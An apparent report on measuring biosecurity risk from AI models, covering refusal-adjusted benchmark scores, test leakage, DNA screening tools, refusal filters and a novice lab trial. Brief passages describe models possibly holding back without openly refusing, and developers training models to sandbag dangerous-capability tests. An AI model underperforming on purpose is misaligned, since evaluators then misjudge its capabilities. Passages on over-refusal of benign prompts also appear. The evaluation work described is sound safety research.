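The older version has the higher raw score, but the newer version has the higher corrected score. The ranges do not show which version could answer more questions correctly, because the newer version's range contains the older version's entire range. The older version would have scored 50% overall if it had answered half of its ten refused questions correctly. The newer version would have matched that score if it had answered 28 of its 80 refused questions (35%) correctly.

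The corrected score assumes that the refused questions were about as hard as the others. This is often doubtful, because models tend to refuse the questions closest to misuse, which may also be the most specialised. In the example, suppose the older version answered all 120 questions that the newer version answered and got 78 right, scoring 65% against the newer version's 60%. The newer version's corrected score was higher only because it had refused many of the hard questions. Comparing two versions on the questions both answered avoids this error but gives no information about the refused ones.

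The same reversal may have occurred with GPT-5.5. On WCB, GPT-5.4's corrected score of 57.2% was higher than the checkpoint's 53.2%. But if refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 scores about 48% and the checkpoint at least 50.6%, so GPT-5.4's higher refusal rate is enough to make it appear the weaker model.

The gap can be much larger on agent tasks. Liu and colleagues report a perfect corrected score for Claude Opus 4.6 on designing DNA fragments, compared with 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Claude refused 58% of its attempts and Gemini refused none, so Claude's score falls to 0.42 if refusals count as zero. Claude's underlying ability could therefore be slightly better than Gemini's or far worse.

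The range of scores a model could have reached without refusing can sometimes show that refusals don't fully explain a low score. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 and refused no attempts, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.70 and refused half of its attempts. Even with full marks on every refused attempt, Sonnet 4.6 would have reached only 0.85, so refusals alone cannot account for its lower score. It may have been worse at the task as set, or it may have held back without openly refusing.

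All these calculations require a clear definition of a refusal. Liu and colleagues count an attempt as refused if the provider's filter blocks it, or if the model cites safety concerns and submits no answer or only a partial one. They use a language model to find the second kind in the transcripts. But a refusal can still contain useful help. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task in ABLE, offered a harmless alternative, and then gave information that would have earned marks on the original task. On three of the nine tasks, its raw score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which would be impossible if refused runs had earned nothing. The corrected score discards those marks, so on these tasks it can understate the help a user would have received.

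Evaluators can avoid much of the guesswork about what a model can do by also testing a version without trained refusals. For a later model, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes access to both such a version and the one that OpenAI expected to launch. The expected launch version achieved the best results so far on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the planning steps, so those results don't measure its ability to plan.

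### Saturation and leaked questions

A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the strongest models. This can happen at scores below 100% because some questions have wrong or disputed answers. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, and a rise from 94% to 95% is almost no evidence of greater ability.

A model can outperform experts long before a test is saturated. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* separates the two with a formula that measures how far a model has moved from the expert score toward a perfect one:

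(model score − expert score) ÷ (1 − expert score)

A result of 0 means that the model matches the experts, and 1 means that it answers everything correctly. On the virology test, the experts averaged 22.1% and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52.0%, which gives a result of 0.38. The checkpoint outscored every expert who took the test, but the test can still register improvement. The biology parts of WMDP and of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, but not the virology test, already showed signs of saturation in that comparison. Agent tasks can also saturate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received full marks in every run of ABC-Bench's robot task, so the task cannot show which is better.

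Replacing a saturated test with a harder one breaks the direct comparison with older models. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* recommends running the old and new tests on some of the same models so that results can still be tracked over time. SecureBio also publishes a dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies and combines their results into a single index. This makes long-term trends easier to see, but it can hide a sharp rise in the one skill that matters most for a particular threat.

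If a test's questions and answers leak into the training data, the model may remember the answers instead of working them out, which makes it look better than it is. Leaked questions could also make a test appear saturated when models would still struggle with new questions of the same kind.

To detect leaks, SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and regularly compares a model's performance on them with its performance on the rest. If a model scored 70% on questions that outsiders have seen and 55% on equally hard private ones, memorised answers would be a likely explanation. SecureBio also places a canary string, a unique piece of text, in its test files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on one of those files.

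SecureBio forbids companies to train on its tests and withholds the solutions to private questions. It also gives companies only summary scores, so they cannot identify particular questions and improve the model on those alone. This protects against both deliberate and accidental leaks. A company could also have the opposite incentive, to train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test while keeping the ability. Comparing scores on private and shared questions would expose this only if the training lowered scores on the shared questions more.

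*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes WCB, MBCT and HPCT as non-public, so most readers cannot judge whether the questions are sound or the answer keys correct. SecureBio suggests sharing such tests privately with independent auditors, which would help, though the public would still have to trust the auditors.

### Why published scores differ

Scores reported under the same test name may come from different tests. SecureBio's full virology test includes images, but some publications use only the questions that can be answered from text. Leaving out the images changes the skills being tested, so the two scores are not interchangeable. The Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, while SecureBio's highest result in April 2026 was 52.0%. The difference could be due to newer models, different questions or different settings.

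Scores also depend on the number of runs and how they are combined. If the margin of 0.6 points on WCB is a standard error from ten runs, a single run would typically be about 2 points away from the long-run average. Reporting the best of ten runs instead of their average would raise the score by about 3 points without any change in the model. The highest score is sometimes the right measure, since an attacker can also ask more than once, but only if the attacker can recognise the best answer.

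The program that surrounds a model, called a harness, can also change scores. It determines which tools the model has and how it works through a task. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without OpenAI's Codex harness and reports that, without it, the model scored about 54% on the virology test, 60% on MBCT and 68% on WCB. Prompts can also change scores. Liu and colleagues found that detailed hints helped earlier models on ABC-Bench, but that later models did better with simpler instructions. Their human experts worked from the older, more detailed instructions, so models and people were compared on slightly different tests.

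Published information does not always explain why scores differ. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 results, SecureBio reports a WCB score of 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, but the April assessment gave 53.2%. The later figure could come from the released version instead of the April checkpoint, or from a different harness, but SecureBio does not explain the difference in its summary. The improvement was about 9 points or about 15, depending on which GPT-5.5 figure is right.

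Outside testers can reduce this problem by running many models under the same conditions. According to Ho and Berg, developers' reports rarely show how one company's model performs on another company's tests, except on public question sets that are saturated. RAND benchmarked 39 models, which allows much broader comparisons than a single developer's report. Ho and Berg caution that such outside evaluations have appeared less often than new models, and that some do not name the models they cover. Readers cannot use an unnamed model's score to judge a particular release.

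### What test scores reveal about risk

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), the best-known criticism of this evidence, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argue that evaluators have concentrated on whether models know biology and have said too little about how that knowledge would lead to harm. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected access to information through a language model with the later steps of an attack.

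They call for an analysis of the whole chain that states precisely who the attacker is, which step holds that person back and how the model would help. Without this, a rising score might only reflect progress at a step that was never an obstacle. They also want evaluators to pay more attention to AI systems built for biology than to general-purpose chatbots.

Some of Peppin and colleagues' conclusions depend on evidence that is now old. They judged that the models available in 2024 posed no immediate risk, partly because studies of GPT-4 and similar models had found no statistically significant uplift in planning an attack. They also knew of no public experiments on AI-written code for automated laboratories. The robot experiment by Liu and colleagues has since provided one, though it covered a single standard procedure and a person assisted the model. Newer results do not answer the broader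 objection, because outscoring every virologist on a written test does not show that an attacker could use the model's answers. Peppin and colleagues still called it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of risk.

SecureBio concedes that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood", and regards large laboratory trials with human participants as stronger evidence. It defends question sets and agent tasks mainly on cost and speed. Building a set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. An adequately sized laboratory trial costs millions, and researchers might manage one a year, while developers release new models every few months. If decision-makers accepted only trial results, they would have no current evidence about most models at release. SecureBio has an interest in the use of these tests because it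 builds them, but the difference in cost and speed does not depend on its opinion.

SecureBio also defends the tests as a way to rule out dangers, but warns that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is much worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. This part of the defence has weakened as models have improved, because SecureBio's four question sets can no longer provide reassurance about the leading models when those models outscore every expert on all four. The sets may still help with smaller models, or with versions from which a developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge.

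For the strongest models, the tests are now more useful as an early warning. An evaluator can run them on each new checkpoint within days and notice a jump in a particular skill before release. A jump does not prove that people would get more help from the model, but it can justify delaying the release or paying for a human trial.

How much weight such a warning deserves depends on how well test scores predict what people achieve. SecureBio proposes testing this by studying the conversations from human trials. If a model failed to help participants avoid a common laboratory mistake, evaluators could write questions about that mistake and check whether newer models answer them correctly. They would then need several trials, with different models, to see whether models with higher scores on these questions also give participants more help. SecureBio calls measures that pass this check "correlates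 of uplift", by analogy with the blood markers that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection.

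## Testing against screening tools

A person who gets a useful answer from a language model may still face obstacles before using it. The developer's filters may block the next request, and a DNA synthesis company may refuse an order. Question sets and agent tasks mostly leave out these checks. An evaluator can include a check by using it to score a model's output, placing it between participants and their goal, or comparing how well it and a language model spot hazards. These uses measure different things, and all the results depend on how well the check works.

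### What DNA providers and AI developers check

Laboratories usually buy long pieces of DNA instead of making them. A customer sends the sequence as a text file, and a provider builds the molecule and ships it. Before filling the order, the provider checks the customer and uses software to look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) describes guidance that asks providers to verify the legitimacy of anyone receiving a sequence of concern and to keep records of the transfer. The guidance also asks manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the laboratory, to build in similar checks.

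Nucleic acid screening began with companies rather than governments. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups wrote screening software for voluntary use. Several tools are now in use, so a result from one may not apply to the others.

AI developers screen requests to their models, while DNA providers screen orders. The model may refuse a request because of its training, or a separate filter may block the request or the reply. A request filter is one of the model's safeguards, so changing it creates a new model version. A DNA provider's screening software is outside the model and changes independently of it.

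Request screening can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to allow the company to make the model's refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An evaluator who tests such a model through an ordinary account learns little about how it would respond to a flagged user.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 invented DNA orders through a screening tool, and 100 of them are hazardous.

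| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous orders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless orders | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Sensitivity is the share of hazardous orders that the tool flags, here 90 ÷ 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless orders that it passes, here 9,702 ÷ 9,900, or 98%. The other 198 harmless orders are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is 2%. The same measures apply to a request filter if "flagged" means refused and "passed" means answered.

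Sensitivity means little without specificity, because a tool that flagged every order would have perfect sensitivity and be useless. Even a tool with high specificity can raise mostly false alarms when real hazards are rare. Suppose a tool catches 90% of hazardous orders and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If a provider received a million orders and only ten were hazardous, the tool would catch nine of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only one flag in roughly 2,200 would be real. Someone has to look into each flag, so providers have a reason to choose a setting that raises fewer flags but misses some hazards.

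Both measures also require an agreed definition of a hazard, and the official definition can change. According to guidance from Rutgers University, the definition in the 2024 US framework was due to widen on 13 October 2026 to cover sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated organism or toxin. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued its promised guidance on applying the new standard.

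A wider definition can lower a tool's measured sensitivity even if the tool stays the same. If the new definition adds 50 hazardous sequences to the 100 in the table, and the tool flags only 10 of those 50, its sensitivity falls from 90% to 67%. Evaluators therefore need to report both the tool and the definition they used.

### Scoring a model's output

One of the three tasks in ABC-Bench, the set of computer tasks by Liu and colleagues, uses a screening check as part of its scoring to test whether a model can design DNA that the check fails to flag. SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint beat the median expert on this task but did not exceed the best score so far.

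The checkpoint refused on 23% of attempts. Its external filters were off, so all the refusals came from the model itself. Even when it refused, it typically submitted a partly correct answer, so the refusal rate overstates how often training led the model to withhold help.

A good score on such a task is evidence that this model version produced output this check did not flag. It does not show that the design would work in a living cell, which takes laboratory evidence, or that a provider would fill the order, because the provider may use different software and its staff may question the customer. A poor score is also hard to interpret if the model refused or made a simple programming error, since neither shows that the check was effective.

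### The model and the tool as a pair

A score from a screening tool applies to one model version and one version of the tool. In a hypothetical evaluation, model A produces 200 designs based on harmless stand-in sequences. The evaluator treats these sequences as hazardous for the test and counts how many designs the tool fails to flag. The tool's maker then updates the tool, and the evaluator runs the same 200 designs through the new version. Later, the evaluator runs 200 designs from a newer model, B, through the updated tool.

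| | Not flagged by the old tool | Not flagged by the updated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 of 200 (25%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Model B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

Model A's result falls from 25% to 5% with the updated tool, although the model and its designs have not changed. If the developer had published A's result with the old tool and B's with the updated one, readers would have seen a drop from 25% to 10% and might have concluded that B was less capable. However, B's designs go unflagged more often than A's with either version of the tool.

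Saving the outputs makes this kind of correction easy, because the evaluator can rescore them without running the model again. If the outputs are too sensitive to keep, the evaluator can at least record the tool's name, version and settings, and the date of its hazard list, so that later evaluators can test both models against the same version.

Rescoring saved designs can understate a model's ability in agent tasks where the model sees the results of a check and revises its work. The model revised those designs using the old tool's results, and it might score higher if it worked with the updated tool from the start. The fall from 25% to 5% would show that the update catches most of the old designs, but the evaluator would have to run the task again to learn what the model can do now.

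### The 2025 study of AI-designed proteins

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of screening tools and AI design, shows how much an update can change. It used open-source AI software to create variants of proteins of concern and checked whether screening tools flagged them. *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised* (heise online) reports that the test covered over 75,000 variants and four screening systems.

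Before the update, thousands of the redesigned variants went undetected, though some tools were weaker than others. A companion report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, found that some of the tools failed to detect such sequences reliably. The project then built and deployed patches. Afterwards the tools detected, on average, 97% of the variants rated as more likely to keep the natural protein's function by computer measures.

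These two findings are not a simple before-and-after comparison, because the 97% covers only the variants judged more likely to work, while the count of thousands is not limited to them. It makes sense to focus on those variants, since missing a protein that does nothing is harmless. But the detection rate then depends on how well the computer measures identify working proteins. If they wrongly exclude some, the 97% leaves out real hazards.

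One tool could also perform well below the average. If the average covers all four systems, three could detect every one of these variants while the fourth detected only 88%. A customer's order usually goes through one provider's software, so the rate for each tool matters more than the average. The change in false alarms also matters, because a tool could raise its detection rate by flagging more of everything.

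The study took place on computers. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Specialised protein-design software created the designs, so the study does not measure how much a chatbot helps anyone. It does show that the screening software had a gap and that updates closed most of it for the designs judged more likely to work.

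The Hindustan Times article notes that the toolmakers had released their fixes before the paper appeared. The study's evidence that screening misses AI-designed proteins therefore applies to old versions of the tools, unless a provider has not installed the updates. The 97% figure is also tied to a particular time, because it comes from the design software available for the study. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre considered predicting future synthetic proteins of concern a significant challenge, since current software looks for known ones.

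### Comparing a language model with a screening tool

Evaluators can also test whether an AI model spots hazards better than existing software. Companies have begun to make such claims. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a Wired article on Radical Numerics, a startup that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Working offline could appeal to providers that don't want to send customers' orders to an outside server, but the accuracy claim comes from the company itself.

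In a fair comparison, evaluators test both systems on the same sequences and report both missed hazards and false alarms. The tool in the first table would catch nine of ten hazards among a million orders and raise about 20,000 false alarms. A language model that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless orders would find one more hazard but raise about 80,000 more false alarms. To compare the two properly, evaluators would adjust the systems' settings until their false-alarm rates matched, then compare their sensitivity.

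The test sequences should also be new to both the screening tool and the language model. The tool will easily recognise a sequence already in its database, and the model may have seen a published one in training. Even if the model does worse overall, it may catch some hazards that the tool misses, in which case a provider could benefit from using both.

This comparison helps a provider choose software. It doesn't directly measure uplift, because recognising a hazard is a different task from helping a person create one. A developer shouldn't cite its model's success at screening as evidence that the model is safe to release.

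### How well request filters work

A test of what an ordinary user could get from a model has to include the model's refusals and filters, so its result depends on how strict they are. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts for measuring this strictness. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand and checked them over three rounds until they agreed on them.

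| Set | Prompts | What SecureBio recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern | 149 | Refuse the general public, but answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

When the user is a member of the public, a model should refuse 398 prompts and answer 144. Sensitivity is the share of the 398 that it refuses, and specificity is the share of the 144 that it answers. When the user is a verified researcher, the model should answer the 149 prompts in the middle set instead of refusing them, so the same behaviour would produce different scores.

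SecureBio ran the prompts on 52 models from 10 developers. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the prompts it should have refused, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Every open-weight model refused less than half. The models differed much less on the benign prompts. Many answered every one, and none answered fewer than 75%. The most cautious models tended to refuse more benign prompts, but mainly those closest to the dangerous topics.

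A model can therefore be lax about high-risk prompts without being unusually helpful to legitimate users. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The top performers refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. If the 66% refers to all 398 prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly answered about 135 and wrongly refused only one or two.

Ranking models by refusal rate alone can put them in the wrong order. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 141 research prompts in 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task is framed in the same way and only the biological risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use (open to both good and harmful purposes). A model that refuses all three prompts in a third of the groups has the same refusal rate as one that refuses only the dual-use prompt in every group, but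 only the second is responding to the risk.

BioTIER measures whether a model answers but doesn't assess whether the answer would help anyone. SecureBio plans to assess the quality of responses, add prompts in languages other than English, and test whether safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. Until then, a high score shows that a model refuses straightforward English requests, but is weaker evidence that its safeguards would stop a determined user.

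SecureBio also ran BioTIER on the GPT-5.5 checkpoint but could not compare its safety with that of GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 was tested with its external filters on and the checkpoint with its filters off. The checkpoint answered benign prompts about as readily as GPT-5.4 and refused fewer harmful ones. The lower refusal rate could be due to the model itself refusing less, the missing filters or both.

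Comparing a released model that has a filter with a new checkpoint that lacks one can be misleading. Suppose the released model refuses 60% of harmful prompts by itself and its filter blocks 80% of the rest, so together they stop 92%. The new checkpoint refuses 70% without a filter. It looks much worse than the released model, even though it is trained to refuse more, and with the same filter it might stop 94%. To separate the effect of the model's training from that of the filter, an evaluator needs to test both models with filters on or both with filters off.

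Developers may change a released model's filters without changing the model's name. During the three months in which SecureBio finished the test and wrote its paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added refusals to the model's API. Its answers to benign prompts did not get worse. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer high-risk prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Reports of a BioTIER score should therefore give the test date as well as the model's name.

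### DNA screening as a barrier

DNA screening is harder to include in a realistic test because evaluators cannot ask participants to order dangerous sequences. They usually have to assume how often screening would stop an order, or measure it separately with harmless stand-ins. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says the risk of a complete attack is very hard to test, so evaluators rely on "snapshots" of how a model might help. She treats gene synthesis screening as one of several layers of defence and assumes that people can get round any single layer.

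Let p₁ and p₀ again be the success rates with and without the model, this time for every step except getting an order through screening, and let s be the chance that an order gets through. If s is the same for both groups and does not depend on who succeeds at the rest, then:

- difference with screening = s × (p₁ − p₀)
- ratio with screening = p₁ ÷ p₀

When screening blocks both groups equally often, it shrinks the difference between their success rates but leaves the ratio unchanged. Suppose 40% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it, and then screening lets through only 10% of orders. The success rates fall to 4% and 2%, so the difference drops from 20 percentage points to 2, but the model still doubles people's chances. If the model also helps its users get through screening, the ratio rises. If 20% of their orders got through instead of 10%, their success rate would be 8%,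 four times that of the comparison group.

All these figures assume that every order is screened. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy for screening synthetic DNA and RNA, which will make that assumption more realistic for some buyers. It replaces a framework that already limited where recipients of federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

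CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers previously attested to their own compliance with screening requirements. The main change under the new policy is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets standards and verifies the organisations that screen orders. The health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers, and recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy from them once the requirements take effect.

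Approved suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to a verified screener. They must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. An institution that violates these rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

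The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes gaps in the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It notes that the rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and a future administration could revise the policy. The rules do not take full effect until October 2027, so an evaluation before then should not assume full compliance even among federally funded buyers.

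Uneven adoption can change a test result more than the screening tool does. In the same example, screening stops nine out of ten orders wherever it is used.

| Assumption about suppliers | Orders that get through | Success with the model | Success without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every supplier screens | 10% | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| 80% of suppliers screen, and buyers choose at random | 28% | 11.2% | 5.6% | 5.6 points |
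| Buyers use a supplier that does not screen | 100% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

The difference varies tenfold between the top and bottom rows, even though the model, participants and screening tool are the same. The middle row is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because someone planning harm has a reason not to choose a supplier at random. A developer that cites DNA screening as a reason to release a model therefore has to show that the people it worries about would have to buy from suppliers that screen. An evaluator can make this assumption clear by reporting results with and without screening and stating which suppliers the calculation covers.

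Adoption of screening may become more even. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that called for legislation to require screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced the letter, which FAI helped to arrange. Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills on screening, and NTI wants them to cover every supplier regardless of who funds the buyer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that requirements for access to the US market could also lead foreign suppliers to screen.

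Measurements of how well screening works may improve before screening covers every order. The November policy directs NIST to test screeners and suppliers by trying to find their weaknesses, though NTI points out that this work depends on funding. If NIST publishes detection and false-alarm rates for each version of a tool, evaluators could use those rates instead of assuming a probability that an order gets through. They would still need a separate estimate of how many orders never reach a verified screener.

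## Trials with human participants

Researchers use randomised controlled trials to test whether people get further with a model than without it. Question sets measure only what the model knows, and screening tests measure only how well one barrier works. In a trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment tends to spread talented and hard-working people across both groups, so if the results differ by more than luck can explain, the model is the likely cause.

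The largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes how Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the control group could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the control group.

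### Participants and task

Active Site recruited adults around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. A random group of adults would probably have done worse. Most of the participants took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end and averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100, and people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The participants had also volunteered for 156 hours of laboratory work and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.

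*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining participants by their experience with AI as well as their knowledge of the subject. Active Site gave all participants the same four-hour course on using language models before assigning them to groups. The course gave them a common minimum of skill but was too short to make anyone an expert user.

Some readers of the trial would have preferred more experienced participants. One commenter on *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, suggests looking for large groups of doctoral or postdoctoral researchers. In reflections published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial wants pilot studies with experts to begin now but expects them to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is less clearly defined in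 original research than in an established procedure.

The trial had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

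The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials and never had to join the tasks into one continuous piece of work. Active Site also simplified the DNA assembly. But participants had only four hours a day for eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, which made the work harder. The success rates could therefore be higher or lower with other tasks or under other conditions.

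### Keeping the control group away from AI

Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, so participants in a control group can easily get help from AI. Active Site supplied laptops and phones and blocked known AI tools on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Control participants could read forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging apps. The two groups worked in separate rooms. Participants agreed not to study the tasks outside the sessions.

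If a share c of the control group uses AI anyway and benefits as much as the AI group, then

measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 control participants said they had never used AI during the study, four said they had used it once or occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Even if the other 11, about 14% of the control group, had all benefited fully from AI, a true difference of 20 percentage points would have appeared as 17, so cheating on this scale could not have hidden a large effect. The survey relied on people to admit breaking the rules, but Active Site's conclusions did not change when it excluded the four who did.

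The AI group could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Active Site added GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the help available differed between the first and last weeks. Some participants relied on the models heavily and others hardly used them. The main analysis was an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who dropped out. It measures the effect of having access to AI, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it well.

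### Random assignment and blinded grading

An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers from a public service run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so outsiders could check that nobody had steered promising people into one group. The statistician randomised the morning and afternoon sessions separately, but only to ensure enough laboratory space. For trials with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends randomising separately within levels of AI experience and subject knowledge, so that chance cannot leave one group with most of the skilled users.

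By chance, twelve people in the AI group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control group. If a degree helps in the laboratory, this imbalance gave the AI group a small advantage, so it is unlikely to explain why that group did no better on the main outcome.

The participants knew whether they could use AI, which could have affected their effort or confidence. The graders did not know which group a sample came from, because participants labelled their samples with code names, two couriers collected them, and staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing. Instruments produced most of the measurements, so the results depended little on graders' opinions.

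Blinding is harder when participants write plans instead of producing samples, because a grader may recognise a chatbot's style. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the answers and checking how closely graders agree, with a correlation above 0.70 as a possible minimum.

### Choosing the outcome in advance

The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. If a model has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. They can avoid this by publicly registering one primary outcome before they start. Active Site registered the share of participants who completed all three core tasks as its primary outcome.

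After the laboratory work ended, Active Site lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original, because it had given participants too little material to reach the original. It also switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers of successes. It made both changes before the analysts knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour a result. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers who change a primary outcome report both the original and the revised analysis.

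The registered test was one-sided, so it could detect a benefit from AI more easily than a two-sided test, but it could not provide evidence that AI made people perform worse.

### What Active Site found

The table combines Active Site's summary of the trial with the statistics in its paper. The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
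|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Producing virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The last row shows the primary outcome. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group succeeded, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

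The best evidence of uplift comes from the task of growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable than the one in the table, because the people who keep attending may differ between the groups for reasons related to AI. The P value is also well above the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* proposes for new claims about AI, and Active Site did not adjust for testing several tasks.

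Active Site combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. It let AI's effect vary between tasks, used the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others, and accounted for differences in participants' skill. Active Site estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect was positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

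These estimates suggest a modest benefit but do not establish one, because Active Site chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and five tasks give little information about how the effect varies across tasks. Still, the upper limit makes an average uplift of three or more unlikely for novices using these models on this type of task.

The AI group also got further through the tasks. Active Site divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Its public summary reports 16 of 17, but the exception in both counts is the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completed a late step had also completed the earlier ones. If AI mainly helped people to start, that early lead would appear again at every later step. A further analysis estimated an 81%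 to 96% probability that AI improved progress, depending on the task.

Partial progress could mean that more of the AI group would have finished with more time. It could also mean that AI helped only until the hardest part, in which case extra weeks would make little difference. A longer trial could distinguish between these explanations.

### How many people a trial needs

Active Site expected far more participants to succeed than did. Based on simulations of the core tasks, it assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test. The arithmetic was correct, but only 6.6% of the control group finished, and a trial needs much larger groups when successes are rare.

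For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people in each group is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

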